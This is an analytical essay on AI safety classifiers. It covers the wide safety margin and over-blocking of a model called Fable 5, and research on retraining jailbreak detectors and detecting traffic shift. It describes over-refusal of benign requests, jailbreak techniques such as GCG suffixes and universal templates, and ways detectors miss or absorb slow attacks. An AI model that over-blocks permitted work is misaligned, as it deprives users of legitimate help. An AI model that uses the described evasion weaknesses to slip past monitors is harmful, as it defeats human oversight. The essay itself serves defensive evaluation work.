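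Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the result a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably harmless. Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier launch. A wide margin is compatible with perfect probability calibration. Suppose a request is harmful with probability $p$, a missed harmful request costs $C_m$ and a wrongly blocked harmless one costs $C_b$. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

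$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong block, the best threshold is 0.1%, and nearly every request just above it is harmless. The fallback lowers $C_b$ because the user still gets an answer, which justifies an even lower threshold. Anthropic can also create a margin in training by labelling probably harmless requests as ones to block. It doesn't say in its posts how much of Fable 5's margin comes from the threshold and how much from the labels.

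In its launch announcement, Anthropic put the share of sessions with a fallback at under 5%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which was per query, because each query in a session is another chance of a flag. If flags were independent, a session rate of 5% would correspond to a query rate of 1% with five queries per session, and to 0.05% with 100. But some users, such as biologists, may trigger flags far more often than others, such as novelists, so knowing the average session length would not be enough to convert one rate into the other.

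In tests with the classifiers and model switching active, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai. An answer from Opus 4.8 after a switch presumably does not count as a refusal, so these rates could stay low even if the classifiers fired often.

The system card also reports results on missed attacks, but only from tests. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to write exploits for known browser flaws, the cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. None tried to evade the safeguards, and the first flag came after an average of 27 turns. An automated attacker that could retry after each block got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single requests within hours but could not reliably get through long tasks in its first days of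 testing. Anthropic can use these results to compare models, but none of them estimates the miss rate on live traffic.

The wide margin affected benchmark scores in outside tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A drop this large suggests that blocked questions were counted as wrong, because Opus 4.8 would have answered many of them correctly. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for sessions. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the benchmark's tasks are not typical of ordinary use.

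### Complaints and appeals

Complaints began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Most of the anger was about the safeguard against frontier AI development, which originally weakened Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

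Anthropic apologised and switched this safeguard to the visible fallback. This changed what happens after a flag, but Anthropic announced no change to the threshold or the policy. The switch still matters for calibration because users cannot report false alarms they never see. A spokesperson warned that false positives might increase while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what users can do about a wrong block. They can report it through a feedback button, or edit the message and try again. People who do defensive security work can also apply for wider access on Opus models. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, as well as the user's message, so the message itself may not have caused the block.

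User reports are a biased source of labels because they come only from people who choose to complain, and an attacker who gets through has no reason to report it. Anthropic could also review a random sample of the requests that the classifiers allowed, because it now keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives.

### A new classifier after a reported bypass

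On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and restored it on July 1 with a newly trained classifier. In Anthropic's tests the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

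In this step, Anthropic mainly retrained the classifier. The policy already covered the targeted behaviour, which Anthropic places in the safety margin and describes as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Retraining can raise the scores of one kind of request, whereas a lower threshold would have blocked more requests of every kind. Harmless debugging evidently resembles the targeted behaviour closely enough that its scores rose too.

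Anthropic does not give the number of test cases behind the 99%, the size of the increase in false alarms or the miss rate on other attacks. An outsider would need the false-alarm and miss rates on the same requests, before and after the change, to tell whether the new classifier is better at separating harmful from harmless coding requests or just blocks more of both. The 99% also applies to only one known technique. Research on fast retraining has studied how well a retrained classifier catches variations of an attack.

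### The August change to the biology classifier

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened its biology classifier. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to permit more benign uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Users could then ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5.

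In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The figure does not cover fallbacks for other reasons. If biology had accounted for half of all fallbacks, for example, the total would have dropped by about 43%.

The policy change alone accounts for part of the drop. The classifier was supposed to block a question about a blood test under the launch policy, but the same block is an error under the August policy. The post doesn't mention a separate threshold change, but even the same threshold would have a different effect because the retrained classifier produces different scores.

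A lower fallback rate does not show whether the classifier became more accurate. If the launch classifier blocks all 10,000 biology requests that users send, two very different updates could each cut fallbacks by 85%.

| Requests | Number | Blocked at launch | Blocked after update A | Blocked after update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday and educational | 9,000 | 9,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Dual-use or harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
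| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Update A blocks every request it should, while update B misses 30% of them. On live traffic, the rate could also fall without an update if biologists gave up on Fable 5 and used another model. None of these counts shows whether the classifier's probabilities are calibrated.

Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the real update was closer to A or to B. A is more plausible after this policy change than after a simple threshold increase, because the new training data taught the classifier to distinguish everyday questions from research.

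### Two meanings of "false positive"

Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, came out on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, yet fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also loosened one policy by allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. The biology safeguards stayed the same.

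A classifier with a wider safety margin can have fewer false positives because it has improved or because the definition of a false positive has changed. In August, Anthropic counted very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. The September system card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and Anthropic blocks requests in the margin on purpose. If the company applied that definition literally, widening the margin would turn some false positives into intended blocks, and the reported number could fall while the classifier blocked more harmless requests.

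## Retraining jailbreak detectors as attacks change

Anthropic has retrained its classifiers several times but has not published how many attacks they miss on live traffic. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used ten months of prompts, in date order, to measure miss rates with and without retraining. Its detector is a refusal classifier that takes only the prompt as input and is designed to detect universal jailbreaks, which are templates that users can combine with any harmful request.

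### Ten months of prompts

The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites and have real dates. The other 3,000 are simulated using JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreak templates. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates at random. About half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They then paired each template with a different harmful request.

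Those 3,000 prompts come from only 74 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average. A detector gets many chances to learn each one, which makes the task easier than defending against attackers who each write their own. The study also leaves out multi-turn attacks and assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of prompts and then left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The 28-day average of each day's lowest jailbreak score also fell gradually, which gave them the idea that a detector could keep up by learning from its own predictions. With only about 13 jailbreaks a day, the lowest score reflects the hardest cases and is weak evidence about typical ones.

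### Retraining on the detector's own labels

In this method, called self-training, people label only the first month of prompts, roughly 2,400 if traffic was even, and the researchers train the first detector on them. At the end of each week, the current detector labels every prompt that arrived. The researchers add these prompts to all the earlier training data, treat the predicted labels as correct and train a new detector for the following week. In one passage Piet and colleagues mention using only high-confidence predictions, but they describe using all of them in the main experiment.

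For comparison, they also retrained a detector each week with the true label of every prompt, though no operator could afford to label every prompt. The table gives the false negative rates.

| Detector | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

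In the last month, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks and the self-trained detector missed 0.3%, whether it was retrained weekly or monthly. If the prompts were spread evenly, the fixed detector missed about 21 jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed about one, with a threshold that depends on about two false alarms.

Piet and colleagues appear to have set each threshold using the test prompts and their true labels, whereas an operator has to choose the threshold for each new detector before its prompts arrive. The results therefore show that self-trained detectors continued to rank prompts well, but not that an operator could have held false positives at 0.1% from week to week.

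### When errors become training labels

Self-training can also reinforce a detector's mistakes. Suppose a new template brings 100 jailbreaks a week, and the detector labels prompts scoring above 0.5 as harmful. Suppose also that each retrained detector gives every prompt with this template a score equal to the share of such prompts labelled harmful so far. The retrained detectors will then catch every later jailbreak that uses the template if the original detector recognised more than 50 of the first 100, and miss every one otherwise.

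| Share labelled harmful | If it recognises 60 at first | If it recognises 30 at first |
|---|---|---|
| After week 1 | 60% | 30% |
| After week 2 | 80% | 15% |
| After week 3 | 87% | 10% |

If the detector recognises 60 of the first 100 prompts that use the template, it scores the template at 0.60 after retraining and catches all 100 prompts the next week. If it recognises only 30, it scores the template at 0.30 and misses every later prompt. By the third week it is 90% confident that the template is harmless, so discarding low-confidence labels would not remove the error. Correcting the labels for new prompts alone would be slow to help. If people labelled all 100 prompts in week 4, only 130 of the 400 labels would be right and the detector would still pass the template, so someone would have to correct the old labels too.

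Slow drift resembles the first case, because the detector recognises most examples of each new variation. Piet and colleagues found that self-training worked less well when the starting detector was weaker. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector that was never retrained missed 2.0%, and one retrained on true labels missed 0.2%. Retraining the self-trained detector less often raised its miss rate to 3.3% (monthly) and 3.7% (every two months).

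Retraining on only the half of each week's prompts about which the detector was least certain, to save computation, also raised the miss rate. With a full month of human labels, the rate was 2.2% instead of 0.2%. Uncertain prompts are the most likely to get wrong labels, so selecting them probably concentrates the errors. Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once, so differences of half a percentage point mean little. The gap of more than two points between self-training and true labels after a one-week start is stronger evidence.

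Malware researchers call this problem self-poisoning (*ADAPT*, 2025). *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca et al., 2026) tested self-training on a monthly stream of Windows files. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that was never retrained caught 56.6% of malware on average. Retraining on its own labels reduced this to 47–52%, while retraining on true labels raised it to 86.7%. The starting malware detector made far more mistakes on later data than the jailbreak detector did, so it had more wrong labels to learn from.

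### Finding jailbreaks by their effects

Self-training cannot correct a detector that confidently passes a completely new kind of attack. For such cases Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt makes a model do. It has three steps:

1. A moderation tool from OpenAI checks the model's answer. Only prompts that produced a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, leaving a reusable template.
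3. The system inserts ten other requests into the template, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model, Mistral 7B. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm helps separate universal jailbreaks from single-purpose prompts. A long violent role-play may produce violent text whatever request is inserted, but that is only one type of harm.

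At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The self-trained detector did better on this dataset but much worse on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search for text that makes a model comply.

| Attack | Caught by self-trained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
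| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% |

Active monitoring can start only after a harmful answer, so it is better for collecting new training examples than for blocking the first attack. Its labels need checking because, when jailbreaks are rare, most prompts it flags at a false positive rate of 1% will be harmless. Piet and colleagues suggest passing the results to human analysts, who could add confirmed attacks to the detector's training data.

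### Learning from one example and resetting the threshold

Once analysts have an example of a new attack, they can train a detector on imitations of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Rapid Response*, using six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers and gradual multi-turn persuasion. A language model wrote variations of each observed attack that asked for other harmful things, producing up to 1,000 per kind of jailbreak. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variations and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat.

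Retraining the detector on imitations of one observed example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% on average. The reduction was 93.6% for modified attacks, such as those using Morse code when the training examples used other ciphers. Across both types of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after training only on repeated copies of the observed examples, compared with 1.3% after training on the full set of imitations.

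After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold so that the system refused the same share of prompts as before. Without this step, a lower attack success rate could mean either that the guard had become better at separating attacks from harmless prompts or that it refused more of everything. Fine-tuning could cause the latter because half of the training prompts were jailbreaks, a far larger share than in real traffic, and training on such a mix tends to raise a guard's scores.

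Suppose guard A stops 95% of attacks and refuses 3% of harmless prompts, while guard B stops 90% and refuses 0.1%. A looks better if we compare only the attacks stopped, but B might stop 98% if its threshold were set so that it also refused 3% of harmless prompts.

The threshold reset was imperfect because Peng and colleagues did it on the training prompts, which the guard had just learned to classify. Harmless prompts it had not seen would probably score somewhat higher, and the refusal rate on WildChat did rise slightly. They conclude that the guard became better at classification, but acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from adapting to WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen in training. They also tested four other defences, such as automatically written text filters, but describe a threshold reset only for the fine-tuned guard, so differences between the five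 methods partly reflect different refusal rates.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

### Treating unfamiliar prompts as attacks

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the noticing. Their guard, based on the small language model GPT-2, measures how far a prompt's internal representation $f(x)$ lies from its training examples:

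$$d(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average representation of the safe or unsafe training prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how much representations normally vary in each direction. The system treats a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. It then updates the guard on that prompt by training a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.

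Yang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak. The distance measure flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The guard typically reached its best detection rate on a new attack after two updates, each on one prompt, though the hardest attack took 38. When the researchers trained one guard on all ten attacks in sequence, it detected every test prompt. But they tested it on each attack right after training it on that attack, so this result does not show whether it could still detect earlier attacks after learning later ones.

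They tested forgetting on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. After the updates, the guard's F1 score on these was about 85%, almost unchanged. Updating all of its weights instead of using LoRA gave 80%. These scores are less reassuring than they look, because so many of the test prompts are unsafe. If the score treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, as is usual, a guard that flags everything gets

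$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} \approx 80.3\%$$

The fully updated guard may therefore have flagged nearly every prompt. Even at 85%, a guard could catch 95% of unsafe prompts while flagging 57% of safe ones. An operator would need the false positive rate before and after each update.

The experiment also avoided the main risk of learning from unfamiliar prompts, because every prompt used for updates was a real attack. Judging from the published figures, the distance measure marked about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. If one prompt in 1,000 were a new jailbreak, the system would mark about 36 ordinary prompts for every attack. Labelling them all as unsafe would quickly teach the guard to block harmless requests. All of the guard's training prompts were shorter than 100 characters, so many ordinary long requests might also look unfamiliar.

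Harmful prompts can also look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats found in customer traffic at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The distance measure never triggered an update on two kinds of misinformation, for which the guard's F1 scores were 18.8% and 70.1%. It marked only 20% to 60% of the prompts from the other four threats.

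Ming and colleagues' system has people confirm each new threat before retraining. This takes about two hours of human work and makes it harder for attackers to plant false examples. The system then generates training data and produces a new guard within 16 to 24 hours. Each update retrains the original language model on all the data the system has kept, so the operator can discard a bad update without lasting effects. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and people took over the remaining one.

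### When a new threshold is not enough

An operator with some labelled examples of a new attack can check whether the detector needs retraining. The operator sets the threshold to give the highest acceptable false positive rate on recent harmless prompts, then counts how many attack prompts score above it. If enough do, the new threshold solves the problem. Otherwise, the detector needs retraining, because the attacks rank among harmless prompts and recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot separate them.

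Piet and colleagues' results for the last month illustrate the second case. The fixed detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Lowering its threshold until the detector flagged ten times as many harmless prompts would still have left 2.5% of jailbreaks undetected. The retrained detector missed 0.3% without the extra false alarms.

The case for retraining is even clearer for one of Sangfor's threats, requests for help with gambling. The old guard caught 42.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones, while the retrained guard caught 98.9% and flagged 1.5%. Changing the old guard's threshold could not have improved both rates, because a higher threshold would have caught no more harmful prompts and a lower one would have flagged no fewer harmless ones. For role-play jailbreaks, the old guard caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but flagged 66.9% of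 harmless ones. A higher threshold might have helped there, but Ming and colleagues report results at only one threshold, so we can't tell.

While a new detector is being trained, lowering the old detector's threshold can help if some of the attacks score just below it. The new detector then needs its own threshold, as a probe does after a model update. Shire and Kim describe a method by Berlin that resets the thresholds at each release of a security detector. It uses the new model's scores on harmless examples to recalculate the threshold for each false positive rate.

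## Detecting a shift from scores alone

Retraining can start only after someone notices a change. The labels that would reveal one arrive late or never, but scores are available immediately, so an operator can compare recent scores with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the distributions differ. Leong tested this approach on four refusal classifiers and five kinds of shift in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026). The figures here come from the October 2026 version, for which Leong fixed an error in the detector and repeated every run.

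### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Leong's main detector stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference and keeps a sliding window with the same number of recent scores. After each prompt, it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_s \,\lvert F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s) \rvert$$

$F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. Suppose the window holds 100 scores, 80 from the same kind of prompt as before and 20 from a new kind that always scores above 0.5.

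| Score $s$ | Reference scores at or below $s$ | Recent scores at or below $s$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 56% | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 72% | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

$D$ is 0.20, the share of new prompts in the window. It would be the same whether the new prompts scored 0.6 or 0.99, because the statistic depends only on the order of the scores.

Two samples from the same source also differ by chance, so the alarm needs a threshold. For a single comparison of two samples of 100, the textbook threshold is about 0.19 at a 5% error rate. But the detector makes a new comparison after every prompt, and any of these hundreds of comparisons could cause a false alarm by chance. Leong therefore ran the detector on 50 streams without any shift, recorded the highest $D$ in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. In one experiment with 100-score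 windows, this gave a threshold of 0.292. About 29 of the last 100 prompts would then have to score above all the earlier ones to set off an alarm.

With only 50 streams, the 97th percentile depends on the second- and third-highest values, so the threshold is uncertain. This may be why false alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another, even though all four thresholds were set by the same rule. The streams used to measure false alarms also overlapped with those used to set the thresholds, so rates on new traffic could be higher.

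These false-alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts, so a service with a million prompts a day would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. An operator would have to set the threshold using much longer streams, which would raise the threshold and slow detection.

### Results from 800 runs

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. Leong ran four classifiers on five kinds of shift, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes for each combination, for a total of 800 runs. Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong fine-tuned on WildGuardMix. The others are the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

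The new prompts were of five kinds:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful requests inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that the GCG program had optimised against DeBERTa

A detection counted as valid if the first alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift produced no alarm. By this standard, the detector succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the matching stream produced an alarm (seven runs had both problems). Every shifted stream produced an alarm, so the success rate mainly reflects how often the detector raised false alarms.

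Valid alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift with a window of 100, and 45.6 prompts after it with a window of 200. The table shows the average delay in prompts with both window sizes pooled.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
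| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| GCG suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The guard models took much longer on paraphrases and Singlish than the small classifiers did. DeBERTa was slowest on the GCG suffixes, probably because the suffixes were built to lower its scores. Leong concludes that each classifier needs its own monitoring settings.

Some of the "paraphrases" in the stream were actually refusals, because the model asked to write them refused in about 14–20% of the cases Leong checked. The Singlish set had a similar problem. Removing the paraphrase refusals that Leong could identify changed the delays only slightly.

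### An alarm does not show lost accuracy

In these streams, traffic switches from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A perfect classifier would give the new prompts much higher scores and quickly set off the alarm, which would never go off if the classifier scored harmful prompts like harmless ones. A short delay therefore suggests, if anything, that the classifier still works. Llama Guard's long delay on Singlish could mean that it missed many of the harmful prompts.

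Leong also tested the opposite case, using 22 prompts whose suffixes had evaded DeBERTa. Most had scored at least 0.95 without the suffix and 0.01 or less with it. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the attacks scored like ordinary harmless traffic. With so few attacks, the test was hard for any monitor. The one on Llama Guard's scores detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs, even though Llama Guard scored most of the same prompts as harmful.

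Harmless text can also set off the alarm. Leong's program truncated every prompt to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long texts lost their harmful part before they reached the classifiers. DeBERTa's alarm still came after 24.5 prompts on average, one of the shortest delays in the table.

The alarm is equally weak evidence that the blocking threshold is miscalibrated, because a rise in harmful prompts can set it off while the classifier's error rates stay the same. Before moving the threshold, an operator should have people label a sample of recent prompts and estimate the error rates from those labels.

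### When only a few prompts are new

Real attacks rarely replace all traffic at once. Leong simulated streams in which a constant share of prompts came from a new source. With a window of 100, the KS detector caught the change in at least 80% of streams only when that share was about 20% or higher. The example above shows why smaller shares are often missed. If 10% of prompts are new, $D$ is only about 0.10, which is within the range of chance variation, and the detector starts the comparison afresh with the next window.

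A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector carries evidence forward from one prompt to the next. In its standard form it computes

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

where $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the new score exceeds the harmless average, and $k$ is a small allowance, 0.5 in Leong's test. On harmless traffic, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. Suppose 10% of prompts are attacks that each score ten standard deviations above average. The sum then grows by 10% × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 per prompt on average and reaches an alarm threshold of 50 after about 100 prompts.

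| Detector | Smallest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts (55% of streams detected) |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |

A moving average that gives recent scores more weight did about as well as CUSUM. Four percent was the lowest share Leong tried, so the real limit of both methods could be lower. But the simulation favoured them in other ways, since it used artificial scores based on one classifier and one kind of shift, ran only 20 streams at each share, and started the detectors exactly when the attack began.

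Even 4% is a lot for a real service. If one prompt in 1,000 is normally harmful, a new jailbreak that made harmful prompts ten times as common would raise their share to only 1%.

More reference scores can make the KS detector more sensitive. In a separate test with 30% new prompts, the detector using 100 reference scores caught the change in 4 of 10 streams, compared with all 10 when using 500. The larger reference set varies less by chance, which let Leong lower the threshold from 0.292 to 0.187.

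Another option is to monitor parts of the traffic separately. Suppose a new attack makes up 1% of all prompts, too few for the detectors above, but half of the prompts on one topic. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to moderate toxic comments. Alongside overall changes in the text, it tracks changes in content that targets identity groups and in the estimated risk of missed toxicity. The narrower monitors detected risks that the overall one missed. Narrower monitors are slower, however, because collecting 100 prompts on a topic with 2% of traffic takes about 5,000 prompts overall. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms.

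### False alarms on varied harmless traffic

Leong's main experiment took all its harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. Ordinary users switch between conversation, programming, fiction and other uses, and a classifier may score each a little differently. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, the KS detector's false alarm rate on DeBERTa's scores rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

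The increase on real traffic could be larger. Before the test, Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. A live system has no labels to separate these false positives from attacks, so they would stay in the stream.

The effect of varied traffic on CUSUM's false alarm rate is unknown. In one run the rate rose to nearly 100%, and in another it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not resolve this discrepancy. An operator who chooses CUSUM for its sensitivity to small changes therefore needs to test it on representative harmless traffic first.

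For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference set regularly so that gradual, harmless changes do not set off alarms. But an attack that grows slowly enough will also become part of the reference set and not set off an alarm.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that standard shift tests can raise unnecessary alarms when a change is mild or benign. Its monitor adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful changes. It then tries to tell whether the correct labels have changed or the inputs have become unlike anything in the earlier data. Scores alone are not enough to detect a change in the correct labels, because that requires some labels.

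### Weighted conformal prediction

After an alarm, an operator may want a new threshold before any labels arrive. The usual split conformal threshold loses its guarantee once new prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore it by giving more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic. The weight of a prompt $x$ is how much more common such prompts have become:

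$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The threshold for a new prompt $x$ is then the lowest calibration score $s$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \leq s} w(x_i) \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)\Big)$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose an operator calibrates on 1,000 harmless prompts, of which 900 are general and 100 concern computer security. Two general prompts and eight security prompts score above the threshold, so the false positive rate is 1%. Security prompts then grow from 10% to 30% of harmless traffic. Each security prompt now gets a weight of 3 and each general prompt a weight of 0.78. The prompts above the threshold therefore count as 2 × 0.78 + 8 × 3 ≈ 25.6 out of 1,000, which means the false positive rate has risen to about 2.6%. The weighted rule raises the threshold to correct this without needing new labels.

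The guarantee requires that the correct label for any given prompt stay the same, and that every kind of prompt in the new traffic had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If the calibration data contains no prompts about security, for example, reweighting cannot make up for the missing examples.

Uneven weights also make the threshold less reliable, because it depends more on fewer prompts. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size:

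$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

In the example, the 1,000 weighted prompts are worth about 692 unweighted ones.

In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights, usually by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, the weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five numbers describing each case. A shift cut the coverage of their prediction intervals from 90% to 82%, and estimated weights raised it to 91%. Text classifiers work with hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt, which makes the weights much harder to estimate.

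### Why the weights collapsed

Leong applied the method to prediction sets with a coverage target of 90%, using 300 calibration prompts. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression on each classifier's embeddings and limited them to between 0.1 and 10 so that no single prompt could dominate. The table shows the results for paraphrases.

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights | Effective sample size |
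|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

For the last three classifiers, the logistic regression separated old and new prompts perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so all 300 weights fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the effective sample size of 300 out of 300, normally a reassuring result, here means that the weighting corrected nothing.

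The small remaining gains came at least partly from a shortcut in the formula. Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of estimating its weight. When calibration prompts had weights of 0.1, a new prompt counted as much as ten of them, which made the threshold slightly more generous.

Perfect separation does not prove that the two groups of prompts are very different. Each Text-Moderation embedding has 768 numbers, and a linear rule with that many adjustable coefficients can separate almost any 500 examples, even if their labels are random. Leong checked this by randomly splitting 500 prompts from the same source into "old" and "new". The regression classified 94% of its training examples correctly but ranked held-out examples no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. An operator can run the same check on held-out prompts before trusting the weights. DeBERTa's embeddings also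 have 768 numbers, but its weights did not collapse, and Leong has no tested explanation for the difference.

More data would help only if the two groups overlap enough. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that this way of estimating weights works well when two distributions are close but is often badly wrong when they are far apart. In that case, an exponential increase in the number of examples reduced the error only linearly.

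Leong partly fixed this by compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The regression could then no longer separate the groups perfectly. On the public jailbreaks, Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights collapsed for both classifiers.

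Llama Guard's improved result is based on an effective sample size of about 20. At that size, coverage typically varies by about six percentage points from one calibration sample to another.

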